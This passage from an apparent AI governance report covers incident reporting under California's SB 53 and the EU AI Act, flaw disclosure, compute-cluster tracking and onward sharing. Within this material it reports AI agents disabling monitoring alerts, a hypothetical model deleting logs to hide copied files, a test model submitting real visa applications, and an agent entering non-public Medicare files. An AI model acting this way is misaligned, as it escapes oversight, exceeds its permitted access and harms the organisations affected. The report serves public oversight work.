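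The definition may soon widen. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's report in response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November and recommends broader incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature adopts them, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. The deadline applies only to developers, so the broader definition would matter more to outsiders, since it determines what anyone can report.

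According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for labs to do so. He does not mention any provision for reports from anyone else.

### Two reports on one form

Two cases show how much an outsider can report using the Californian form. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anyone who read OpenAI's disclosure could try to report this behavior. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a model used inside another company deletes log entries to hide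 that it has copied files past a security filter, and the company tells nobody.

| What the form requires | Agents able to disable monitoring (disclosed) | Model that deleted its logs (undisclosed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | The date of the disclosure; the behaviour itself came earlier | In the company's records |
| Why it qualifies | Possibly the deception category | Probably the deception category, if this was not a test designed to provoke deception |
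| Description | A summary of OpenAI's account, with a link | Which files, which filter, and how staff noticed |
| Internal use | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | Yes, but only staff know |

An outsider could fill in the report on OpenAI's agents in half an hour, but it would not fully show that the deception category applies. The law covers a model that actually uses deceptive techniques, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An ability to switch off monitoring might not meet that test. The sender should acknowledge this uncertainty and ask the office to find out what the agents did.

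Such a report would be useful even though it contained no new facts. Cal OES could check whether OpenAI had filed anything about the same behaviour, which would take a few minutes if it had. If OpenAI had filed nothing, officials would have a specific reason to ask why. Sending such a report is one of the few ways an outsider can question a developer's decision about what to report.

An employee could report that the logs had been deleted, with some legal protection, and an evaluator might if it had access to the company's monitoring records. Other organisations would learn of the deletion only if the model's actions affected them.

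Those effects can be easy to miss because a victim often can't interpret the evidence it has without the developer's help. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing between May and August 2026. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The department had presumably received all 20 applications but had little reason to connect them with an AI company.

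### Complaints and alerts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains three routes for outsiders, in Articles 85, 89 and 90.

| Route | Who can use it | Subject | Recipient | Duty to reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint, Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | Any breach of the Act | National market surveillance authority | None in the Act, though the authority must take the complaint into account |
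| Complaint, Article 89 | "Downstream providers", who build AI products on someone else's model | A breach by the model's provider | AI Office | None in the Act |
| Qualified alert, Article 90 | The scientific panel of independent experts | A concrete risk across the Union, or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk | AI Office | None in the Act; the Commission may investigate |

Article 85 lets nearly anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, including people who aren't victims or EU citizens. But these authorities mainly police AI products, and the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. If a campaign group complained in Dublin that a developer had skipped the risk assessment for its newest model, the Irish authority couldn't penalise the developer. It could ask the Commission to use its powers if it needed that help for its own work.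 A complaint about a product like ChatGPT may be more effective, because the AI Office can act as the surveillance authority when one company makes both the model and the product.

Article 89 lets downstream providers complain directly to the AI Office, but this excludes most civil society groups. A complaint must identify the model provider's contact point, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant believes the provider has broken them. A university team that only tested a commercial model would not qualify, but a non-profit that used the model to build a free advice tool for the public would seem to, since the Act counts organisations that supply AI products free of charge as providers.

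Under Article 90, the scientific panel can raise an alert about a danger even if nobody has broken a rule, so this is the best of the three routes for a newly discovered capability. The panel's members must be independent of AI providers. Outside researchers can't require the panel to act, but they can send evidence to its members, and the panel may include any information it considers relevant in an alert.

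None of the three articles requires the recipient to tell the sender what happened. Under EU data protection law, a regulator must keep a complainant informed of the complaint's progress and outcome, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court. A similar rule in Article 85 would give groups more reason to spend time on a careful complaint, and authorities would still be free to disagree with it.

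### Incidents seen in use

The public contributes three kinds of reports: incidents seen in use, flaws found by independent testing, and breaches of a developer's published commitments. Each kind needs different evidence, and California's form covers only some of the incidents.

People have been recording AI incidents for years without an official channel. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which collects public accounts of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news story. Editors check the submission and group accounts of the same event under one number. They describe the developer, deployer and victims as "alleged", which lets them record a credible claim without endorsing it.

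A regulator could use the database to look for earlier cases when a new report arrived and to check whether widely reported incidents were missing from developers' filings. Developers' own records are thin. Before SB 53 took effect, Rishi Bommasani told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his Stanford University group had recently studied carried out incident reporting regularly.

The database is much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. Its entries depend on what journalists cover, and a strange chatbot conversation may get a dozen articles while a failed industrial system gets none. A rise in entries could mean more incidents, more users or more press interest. The database also can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many times people used these systems without trouble.

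Direct reports from users would fill some of these gaps, particularly as companies give AI agents more freedom. Matias and Zhang write that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Many people who run them have no relationship with a frontier developer. If one of these agents deletes a small firm's accounts, the firm is likely to be the only witness, and the event is too small for a newspaper to cover or for SB 53 to apply. A state emergency office would have little reason to look into one such case, but fifty similar cases involving the same model would deserve its attention.

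### Flaws found by independent testing

A flaw is a weakness in a model that other people can reproduce, whether or not it has hurt anyone. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, eventually produced pieces of its training data, including real people's contact details. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published. The finding wouldn't have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, had the law existed then, because no injury had occurred and the model hadn't deceived anyone.

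Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a system for such findings, drawing on the way software companies handle security flaws. It has three parts:

- a standard report form and agreed rules of conduct for researchers;
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules;
- shared infrastructure to pass a report to every company the flaw may affect.

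The shared infrastructure matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and may not know which others to tell. A clearing house would solve the same problem for dangerous capabilities, and one office could handle both kinds of report.

The legal protection is a safe harbour, a promise that someone who meets stated conditions will not face a lawsuit or punishment. Researchers want one because testing a model's defences can break the company's terms of service. To the company, someone testing whether a chatbot will help make a nerve agent looks much like someone who wants to make one. Several of the same researchers argued in 2024 that companies should also promise not to close the accounts of people doing good-faith research. This second promise may matter more in practice, since a company can suspend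 an account in seconds and seldom needs to go to court.

The main worry is that a malicious user could claim to be doing research after the company caught them. The safe harbour could make this difficult by requiring researchers to register the project or report the flaw promptly, stop once the flaw is clear, leave other users' data alone, and keep dangerous details private until the company has had time to respond. It should let a company suspend a suspicious account while checking whether these conditions were met, and give the researcher a way to appeal.

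A company's promise can't bind prosecutors or another company whose systems the researcher touches. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but a study of whether a model shows racial bias or helps with weapons isn't obviously security research. Legislators could remove some of the doubt by protecting good-faith reports to a named public office. The protection should cover a researcher who tells that office and the developer on the same day, because requiring the developer's permission first would let the developer delay the warning to the government.

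### Breaches of published commitments

SB 53 turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so anyone can check the documents released with each model against the framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, did this within days of OpenAI releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the company's framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place before release.

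OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and its tests indicated that the model lacked this ability. It acknowledged that it could not measure this ability definitively and relied on substitute tests.

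The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, also said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether its clarification explained what the framework had always meant or changed the framework. If it only explained the framework, the company has a reasonable defence. If it changed the framework, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days and to comply with the old version until then. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the exception doesn't mention failures to comply. OpenAI's concession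 about the wording therefore helps it more against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its commitments.

No official finding on the allegation seems to have followed. In February the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. In November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack instead, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A published ruling upholding or rejecting the Midas Project's complaint would have clarified how precisely every large developer must follow its own framework.

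A broken commitment is not a critical safety incident, so a complaint about one doesn't belong in Cal OES's portal. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, the attorney general must keep a whistleblower hotline for people with information about possible violations of law by companies. Staff must refer calls to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The hotline is a reasonable route for a tip, but it wasn't designed for comparing two long technical documents.

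### Weak evidence, rival interests and hidden risks

Developers could reasonably object that nobody has verified these reports. A screenshot is easy to forge, and an honest user may mistake a joke or an ordinary error for something dangerous. Requiring evidence that suits the claim would address this objection.

| Report | Evidence to require | A quick official check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident seen in use | Date, product, what the user asked, original records of the result | Ask the developer for its log of the session |
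| Flaw found by testing | Model version, steps, number of attempts and successes | Repeat the steps, unless this would be dangerous |
| Breach of a commitment | The exact promise and the document or event that conflicts with it | Read both |

On this test, the Midas Project's complaint was strong. Officials could have read both documents in a day, even if deciding what they meant took longer. Reports from companies need checking as well. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI says it has been transparent and engaged constructively with his office, and no court has yet ruled on the dispute.

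Another objection is that outsiders' reports may serve a campaign or a competitor. This concern has some basis in California, where Encode, whose general counsel backed the Midas Project's reading, co-sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, supported the bill. OpenAI sent both Encode and the Midas Project legal demands for details of their contacts and funders, especially Elon Musk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it wanted to preserve evidence for its court case against Musk, while the groups called the demands intimidation.

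Officials could deal with this by having organisations declare, when they file, whether they compete with the developer, are in a lawsuit with it, or take money from its competitors or its opponents in a lawsuit. The office should keep these declarations confidential, because some groups would choose not to report if the developer could see who their donors were.

A source's self-interest is a reason to check its report more carefully, but a poor reason to reject it. The meaning of OpenAI's framework doesn't depend on who asked about it, and competitors may be the best judges of each other's technical claims. Companies also have interests in the rules they propose. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California in August 2026 to extend it to the monitoring of models during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after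 its own cybersecurity incidents* that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extension could burden smaller rivals and might also be necessary for safety. Similarly, a watchdog that wants publicity can be right about a broken commitment.

Developers should also get a chance to respond before officials publish an accusation or penalise them. Ten working days would be enough for most cases, with exceptions when lives are at risk or the company might destroy evidence. Responses can also add information. From OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project, the public learned how the company interpreted its own framework and how uncertain its autonomy tests were. Before passing on a complaint, staff would have to remove anything that identified a sender who wanted to stay anonymous.

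The hardest objection to answer is that most of the dangers that worry regulators arise in training or internal use, which the public cannot see. If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, even a state with legal powers can struggle to find out what happened. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events. A public channel would not change that for events that stay inside the company.

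However, a visible incident can lead to the discovery of hidden ones. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Bonta's office says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. GovAI says the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as from AI developers. In each case, an outsider had to notice a first event or a developer had to disclose it voluntarily.

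Several weak reports can also add up to good evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single report of a flaw has a 20% chance of being right, and that each further report is four times as likely to arrive if the flaw is real as if it isn't. A second report then raises the chance to 50%, and a third to 80%. This works only if the senders are independent. Reports from three people who copied the same viral post count as one, so the form should ask how the sender first heard of the problem.

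To use patterns in this way, an office would have to record the model and version in a standard format and search earlier reports whenever a new one arrived.

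## Who can report on compute clusters

Outsiders can see much more of a compute cluster than of a model, which a developer can keep entirely to itself. A cluster large enough to train a model fills whole buildings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports on its page *AI data centers* that data centres for frontier AI use as much power as small cities and can go from empty land to operation in under two years. To build one, a company has to deal with chip makers, a power company and a planning office, all of which keep records.

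The 2024 BIS proposal relied on owners to report their clusters, and nothing has replaced it. Records held by others could supply some of the information the government lost. If a reporting duty on owners ever returns, the same records could be used to check their reports.

### What each source knows

| Source | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the chips | Type and number of chips, how they are linked, who rents them | What a customer runs on rented chips |
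| Cloud provider | Each customer's account, how many chips it uses and for how long | The customer's purpose, or its use of other clouds |
| Chip seller | Type and number sold, and the first buyer | Where the chips go after a resale |
| Utility or grid operator | Location, peak demand, date of connection | Which chips draw the power, or how much the site generates itself |
| Planning or environmental authority | Buildings, backup generators, planned expansion | Whether the company will go ahead, and with which chips |
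| Outside analyst | Estimated size and progress of construction | Who uses the chips, and for what |

A cluster's owner can be hard to identify. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, involves at least OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe, and Crusoe published the figures on the site's power and chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. President Biden's order avoided this problem by covering anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, but several companies might then have reported the same chips.

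Utilities learn about a data centre early because they have to build its power connection. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that operators tell utilities the maximum power the site will need. The site may never draw that much, since companies delay, shrink or abandon projects. In October 2026 the Energy Department told federal regulators that continuously tracking such changes would help to charge the right customers for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). An AI office could use the record of these changes to find out when a cluster had started work.

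A second-by-second record of power use might reveal a little about what the chips are doing. During training, demand can jump or fall in under a second as the system switches between computing and saving its progress. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs lower and steadier power that varies with users' activity. A site devoted to one large training run might therefore be recognisable. But Maksimov notes that most large sites have no real-time monitoring, so engineers investigating a sudden drop in demand have to use recordings made nearby. At a shared site, the record would also combine one tenant's training with another's chatbot traffic.

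### The power needed at the BIS threshold

Suppose a utility learns that a company wants 75 megawatts (MW) for a new data centre. That may or may not be enough power for a cluster at the BIS threshold of 10^20 operations per second, depending on how BIS counts operations.

The proposal in the Federal Register counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It excluded the gain from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doubles a chip's advertised speed. It didn't specify the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates the 8-bit speed by halving Nvidia's specification of 3.958 × 10^15 to remove sparsity, which gives 1.979 × 10^15.

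The other number needed is the power per chip. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, reportedly had 200,000 chips and a capacity of 300 MW in 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip including cooling and other overheads.

| Precision | Operations per second per H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 | Power at 1.5 kW each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | About 1 × 10^15 | About 100,000 | About 150 MW |
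| 8-bit | About 2 × 10^15 | About 50,000 | About 75 MW |

The company's 75 MW is therefore just enough to reach the threshold at 8 bits, but half of what it needs at 16. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit figure is probably the better guide. BIS would have had to choose between the two in its final rule, because an owner of 60,000 H100s would have been above the threshold at 8 bits and well below it at 16.

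Power per H100 equivalent is similar at another site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment, or 1.19 kW per H100 equivalent. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads, Epoch's usual allowance for Google, brings this to 1.43 kW.

This number will fall as chips improve. Epoch projects that in the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW, or about 0.52 kW each including overheads. A cluster at the 8-bit threshold would then need only about 26 MW. An office that used power to choose which sites to ask about would have to keep lowering its cut-off.

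The arithmetic gives the size of a site but not its use. Even for Omaha, Epoch AI labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". AI data centres may be used to run experiments, train models or serve users, and Epoch AI points out that the buildings at one site may not be networked together. A site with 100,000 chips could be used to train one frontier model, answer questions for millions of people, or rent 5,000 chips to each of 20 companies. Only the first use would much interest an office that wanted to know about training runs.

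### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and earlier databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Permits provide some of the details. Backup generators usually run on diesel, so a company installing them normally needs an air quality permit, which lists how many there will be and how powerful they are. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

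Epoch's analysts estimate a cluster's power mainly from its cooling system. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the chips can draw. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count and measure its fans, and estimate its capacity by comparing it with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They multiply this by the number of units and subtract the heat from other equipment. They then calculate the number of chips from the power, assuming the type of chip the owner was probably installing at the time.

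An estimate based on a count of seven cooling towers, with two 5.5-metre fans each, put the capacity of one building in Omaha at 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the standard industry formula.

Most estimates are less accurate than that. According to Epoch AI, 80% of its estimates of computing power supply should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch estimated that the company in the example had 75 MW, the likely range would be about 54 to 105 MW, or 36,000 to 70,000 H100s. At 8 bits, that is 0.7 to 1.4 times the BIS threshold, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the owner had a duty to report. Even if the analyst had identified the chips correctly, the estimate would have to reach about 105 MW before the whole range lay above the threshold.

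Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch first analysed a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, it treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they might have missed a smaller error. Their estimates are better when they have several independent sources. For Abilene they had six, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW.

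Epoch also misses many sites. It estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, and some local governments don't put permits online. Sites below 100 MW, which would include a cluster at the 8-bit threshold, are less likely to attract attention.

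A Harvard-led study published in November 2026 had a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* reports that the researchers started with 675 possible sites from a commercial database and confirmed 403 using satellite images and building maps. The study's Virginia sites used the equivalent of about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reports that Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two percentages cover different areas, and the study left out smaller data centres, but the gap suggests how much utility data can add to outside estimates.

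Other analysts sell their results instead of publishing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions SemiAnalysis, whose model is available only to paying companies. It also notes that Epoch publishes its methodology but does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. An official who received a report based on satellite images would need that explanation so that a second analyst could repeat the fan count.

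Outside analysts have no records that a law could compel them to hand over, so a voluntary reporting channel suits them better than a legal duty to report. Their most useful report would identify a large site that its owner had not declared. The office could then ask the owner how many chips the site has instead of relying on the analysts' estimate.

### Chip sales and a registry

The Future of Life Institute proposed in 2024 that BIS set up a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States, including the individual chips in each. Several groups would supply the information:

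- chip makers would report large purchases and the identity of the buyers;
- data centres would report the models and numbers of their chips and their total computing power, with prompt updates after large acquisitions;
- companies that owned large clusters would report it when they sold a significant number of chips;
- AI developers would report which hardware they had used for training.

Having several sources would let BIS compare them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip maker reports selling 60,000 H100s to a company whose data centres report only 45,000. The other 15,000 might be in a warehouse, in another firm's building or with a new buyer. If the company has sold them, the registry should contain a report of the sale. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to use, so BIS could ignore most gaps that closed within a quarter or two and ask about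 the rest.

Sales reports would miss chips that a company designs for its own use. Epoch believes the Omaha site runs four types of Google's own chips, which Google doesn't have to buy from a seller like Nvidia. The registry would depend on Google's data centre reports for information on these chips, unless BIS also collected reports from the factories that make them.

In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that added reporting requirements and a customer vetting form for companies that make and package advanced chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The rule's purpose was export control, so the reports wouldn't amount to a list of American clusters. Government researchers also use sales data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses planned equipment shipments to estimate that data centres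 could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030.

Chips can move after a sale, so the Future of Life Institute also wanted standards for checking the registry more directly over time. It suggested building a mechanism into the chips that would show roughly where they were. This would help detect smuggling and undeclared resales but wouldn't show what the chips were computing. A simple registry of sales and sites could start without this mechanism.

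### Cloud customers

Only a customer and its cloud provider know how many chips that customer is using. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule for cloud providers, separate from its proposal about models and clusters. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, and would let the Commerce Department restrict certain foreign customers' access. Providers would also have to report any foreign person they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

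The rule doesn't appear to have become final. An archive copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected in March 2025, lists it only as proposed. The requirement to report AI training came from the Biden order that President Trump revoked, but the identity checks came from an earlier order of January 2021, so BIS could probably finalize the checks without the reporting requirement.

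Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended the same division for a different reason. They supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the reporting of AI training until allied countries had similar rules. Otherwise developers, whether honest or not, might move to foreign cloud companies that didn't have to report them. They also wanted BIS to define a "large" model by a compute threshold, because providers can count the chips a customer rents but would struggle to judge whether the customer's model might be good at hacking.

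The rule would have done little to show who was training frontier models in the United States, because it covered only foreign customers. The Future of Life Institute proposed extending the checks to American customers who used a lot of computing power, and asking them to describe its intended use. A customer could lie, but the description would be specific enough for officials to test later.

A customer might also rent 25,000 H100s from each of two providers, and neither would know that it had 50,000 in all. An office that received reports from both could add up the totals if both reports used the same legal name or company number for the customer. Providers would therefore need to report rentals well below the threshold for a whole cluster.

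### Energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the American government's energy statistics agency, may soon know more about data centres than any AI regulator. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot surveys: one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and asked each to report on at least one of its sites. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed questions about annual electricity use, on-site power generation, floor area, cooling and servers, and said it planned to develop a mandatory national survey.

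On 27 November EIA proposed the national version, Form EIA-872, for all data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend just under nine hours each per year, or 12,200 hours in total, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice leaves open whether answering will be mandatory. Comments are due by 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year. A bill before the Senate in November, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would direct EIA to measure data centres' electricity use.

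Europe has required data centres to make similar disclosures since 2024, as devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* mentions. A Commission regulation adopted that year under the Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report to a European database each year. The reports cover each site's floor area, energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, and the power demand of its computing equipment. The database publishes totals for each country and for the Union, but figures for individual sites stay confidential.

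American utilities have also started to supply information. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring them to report customers above 50 MW to a registry of large loads, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026).

| Scheme | Who reports | Smallest site covered | Rough equivalent in H100s | Covers a 26 MW cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
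| Proposed EIA survey | Data centres | 1 MW of computing equipment | 800 | Yes |
| EU database | Data centres | 500 kW of computing equipment | 400 | Yes |
| US large-load registry | Utilities | 50 MW in total | 33,000 | No |

The registry would include a cluster of 50,000 H100s today. If the Omaha projection is roughly accurate, by 2028 a cluster with the same computing power would be too small to be included.

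Neither energy survey could replace a safety report. Their questions concern energy rather than models, and both are annual, so a company could finish a training run long before it filed. EIA would collect its data under a law that protects statistical information, so it couldn't simply pass one company's answers to an AI regulator for enforcement. Maksimov wants Congress to make AI data centres report training and inference separately, to help grid planners. That requirement would bring an energy survey closer than any other to showing the government who was training models on a large scale.

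### Universities and public laboratories

Universities and public laboratories also own clusters, and the BIS proposal would have covered a university whose cluster was large enough. A private contractor running a national laboratory would probably have had to report as well, since the proposal applied to any entity organised under American law. It was less clear whether a laboratory that was part of the federal government would have had to report.

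BIS expected that in practice only well-resourced technology companies would exceed its thresholds. A university with 5,000 H100s has about 10^19 operations per second at 8 bits, a tenth of BIS's threshold. The Future of Life Institute suggested lowering the threshold to 10^19, which could have extended reporting to academic machines that BIS didn't expect to cover.

A public body that owns a compute cluster should have the same basic reporting duty as a company with an equally large one, because stolen chips or an undeclared training run would be just as serious. The duty would be fairly easy to meet, since public computing centres usually allocate time through written applications and so already know who is using the machine and for what research, which a commercial cloud provider often doesn't. They could report the cluster's size once, update it after an upgrade, and report a project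 only if it was likely to exceed the compute threshold for a frontier model. Laboratories that do secret defence work would need a classified route for reporting the same information.

New York's exemption for academic research and Empire AI, its shared research facility, seems too broad for any future duty to report on clusters. The state had a reason to spare professors from writing a safety framework, but a facility manager would need no more than an hour to report how many chips the facility has.

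### Security, confidentiality and what to ask

A list of large clusters could help a saboteur, but hiding their locations from a regulator would protect very little, because anyone can already find many of these sites in satellite images and public permits. An attacker would gain more from facts that aren't visible from above, such as which building holds a developer's model weights or which cables the site can't run without. A register doesn't need those facts, and without them, someone who stole it would learn little more than Epoch AI already publishes.

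Customer information is more sensitive. A cloud provider's records could reveal that a developer was preparing a new model, and operators treat even their electricity use as a trade secret. Maksimov suggests that EIA remove names and combine the figures before publishing them. That works only when there are many sites. The Harvard-led study included only two in Wyoming. If different companies owned them, each could subtract its own figure from the state's total and learn the other's. An agency could combine Wyoming's figures with those of neighbouring states, as statisticians often do with small groups.

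Publishing only combined figures hides individual companies' data from readers but doesn't limit what the agency itself holds. To limit that, the law could let cloud providers withhold a customer's name until that customer's use passed a set level, and then require a report on that customer alone. Thousands of small firms that rent a few hundred chips would never appear in the agency's records.

Utilities could fairly object that they know about electricity and not about AI. They can't tell a training run from a busy chatbot, and a cryptocurrency mine can draw as much power as either. A law shouldn't ask them to guess, because a wrong guess could start an investigation of an innocent customer. It could ask for facts they already have:

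- the address of the site;
- the legal names of the customer and, if the utility knows it, the owner;
- the maximum power agreed, and the highest amount used so far;
- the date of connection and any planned increase.

This would be enough to check an owner's report. Suppose an owner declares 40,000 H100s, which should need about 60 MW, and the utility reports a peak of 120 MW. The site might have other kinds of server, less efficient cooling or more chips than the owner declared. The office wouldn't know which, but the owner would have to explain the other 60 MW if asked.

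The check works less well when a site generates its own electricity, because the utility measures only what passes through its meter. A data centre running partly on gas turbines could have twice as many chips as its grid connection suggests. But the turbines need air quality permits, so the office should get the local authority's figures and add them to the utility's.

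## Passing reports to other public bodies

The office that receives a report often can't do much about it. California's emergency office, for example, may learn that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, but it doesn't run that network and has no laboratory for testing the agent. Other public bodies run such networks or have such laboratories, but they can help only if someone tells them. When the office that received a report passes it to another organisation, this is called onward sharing.

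The US government was already receiving reports from developers in 2024, but O'Brien and colleagues found problems in the system that limited what it could do with them. They also found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as a model that deceives people or acts on its own. Officials who received a report about one of these risks might not know where to send it next.

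### The Medicare case

In Australia in 2026, a company reported an incident late and the government was slow to share information internally. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

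The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline, in Australian eastern time:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of past training and test runs.
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email that day.
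- At 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, a Friday, the agency's cybersecurity staff found it in their daily check of the inbox.
- On 14 September they began to test whether the flaw was real, and on 15 September they confirmed it.
- The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Some accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

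OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister earlier, on 1 September. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia, notes criticism of the company for not raising the breach at that meeting.

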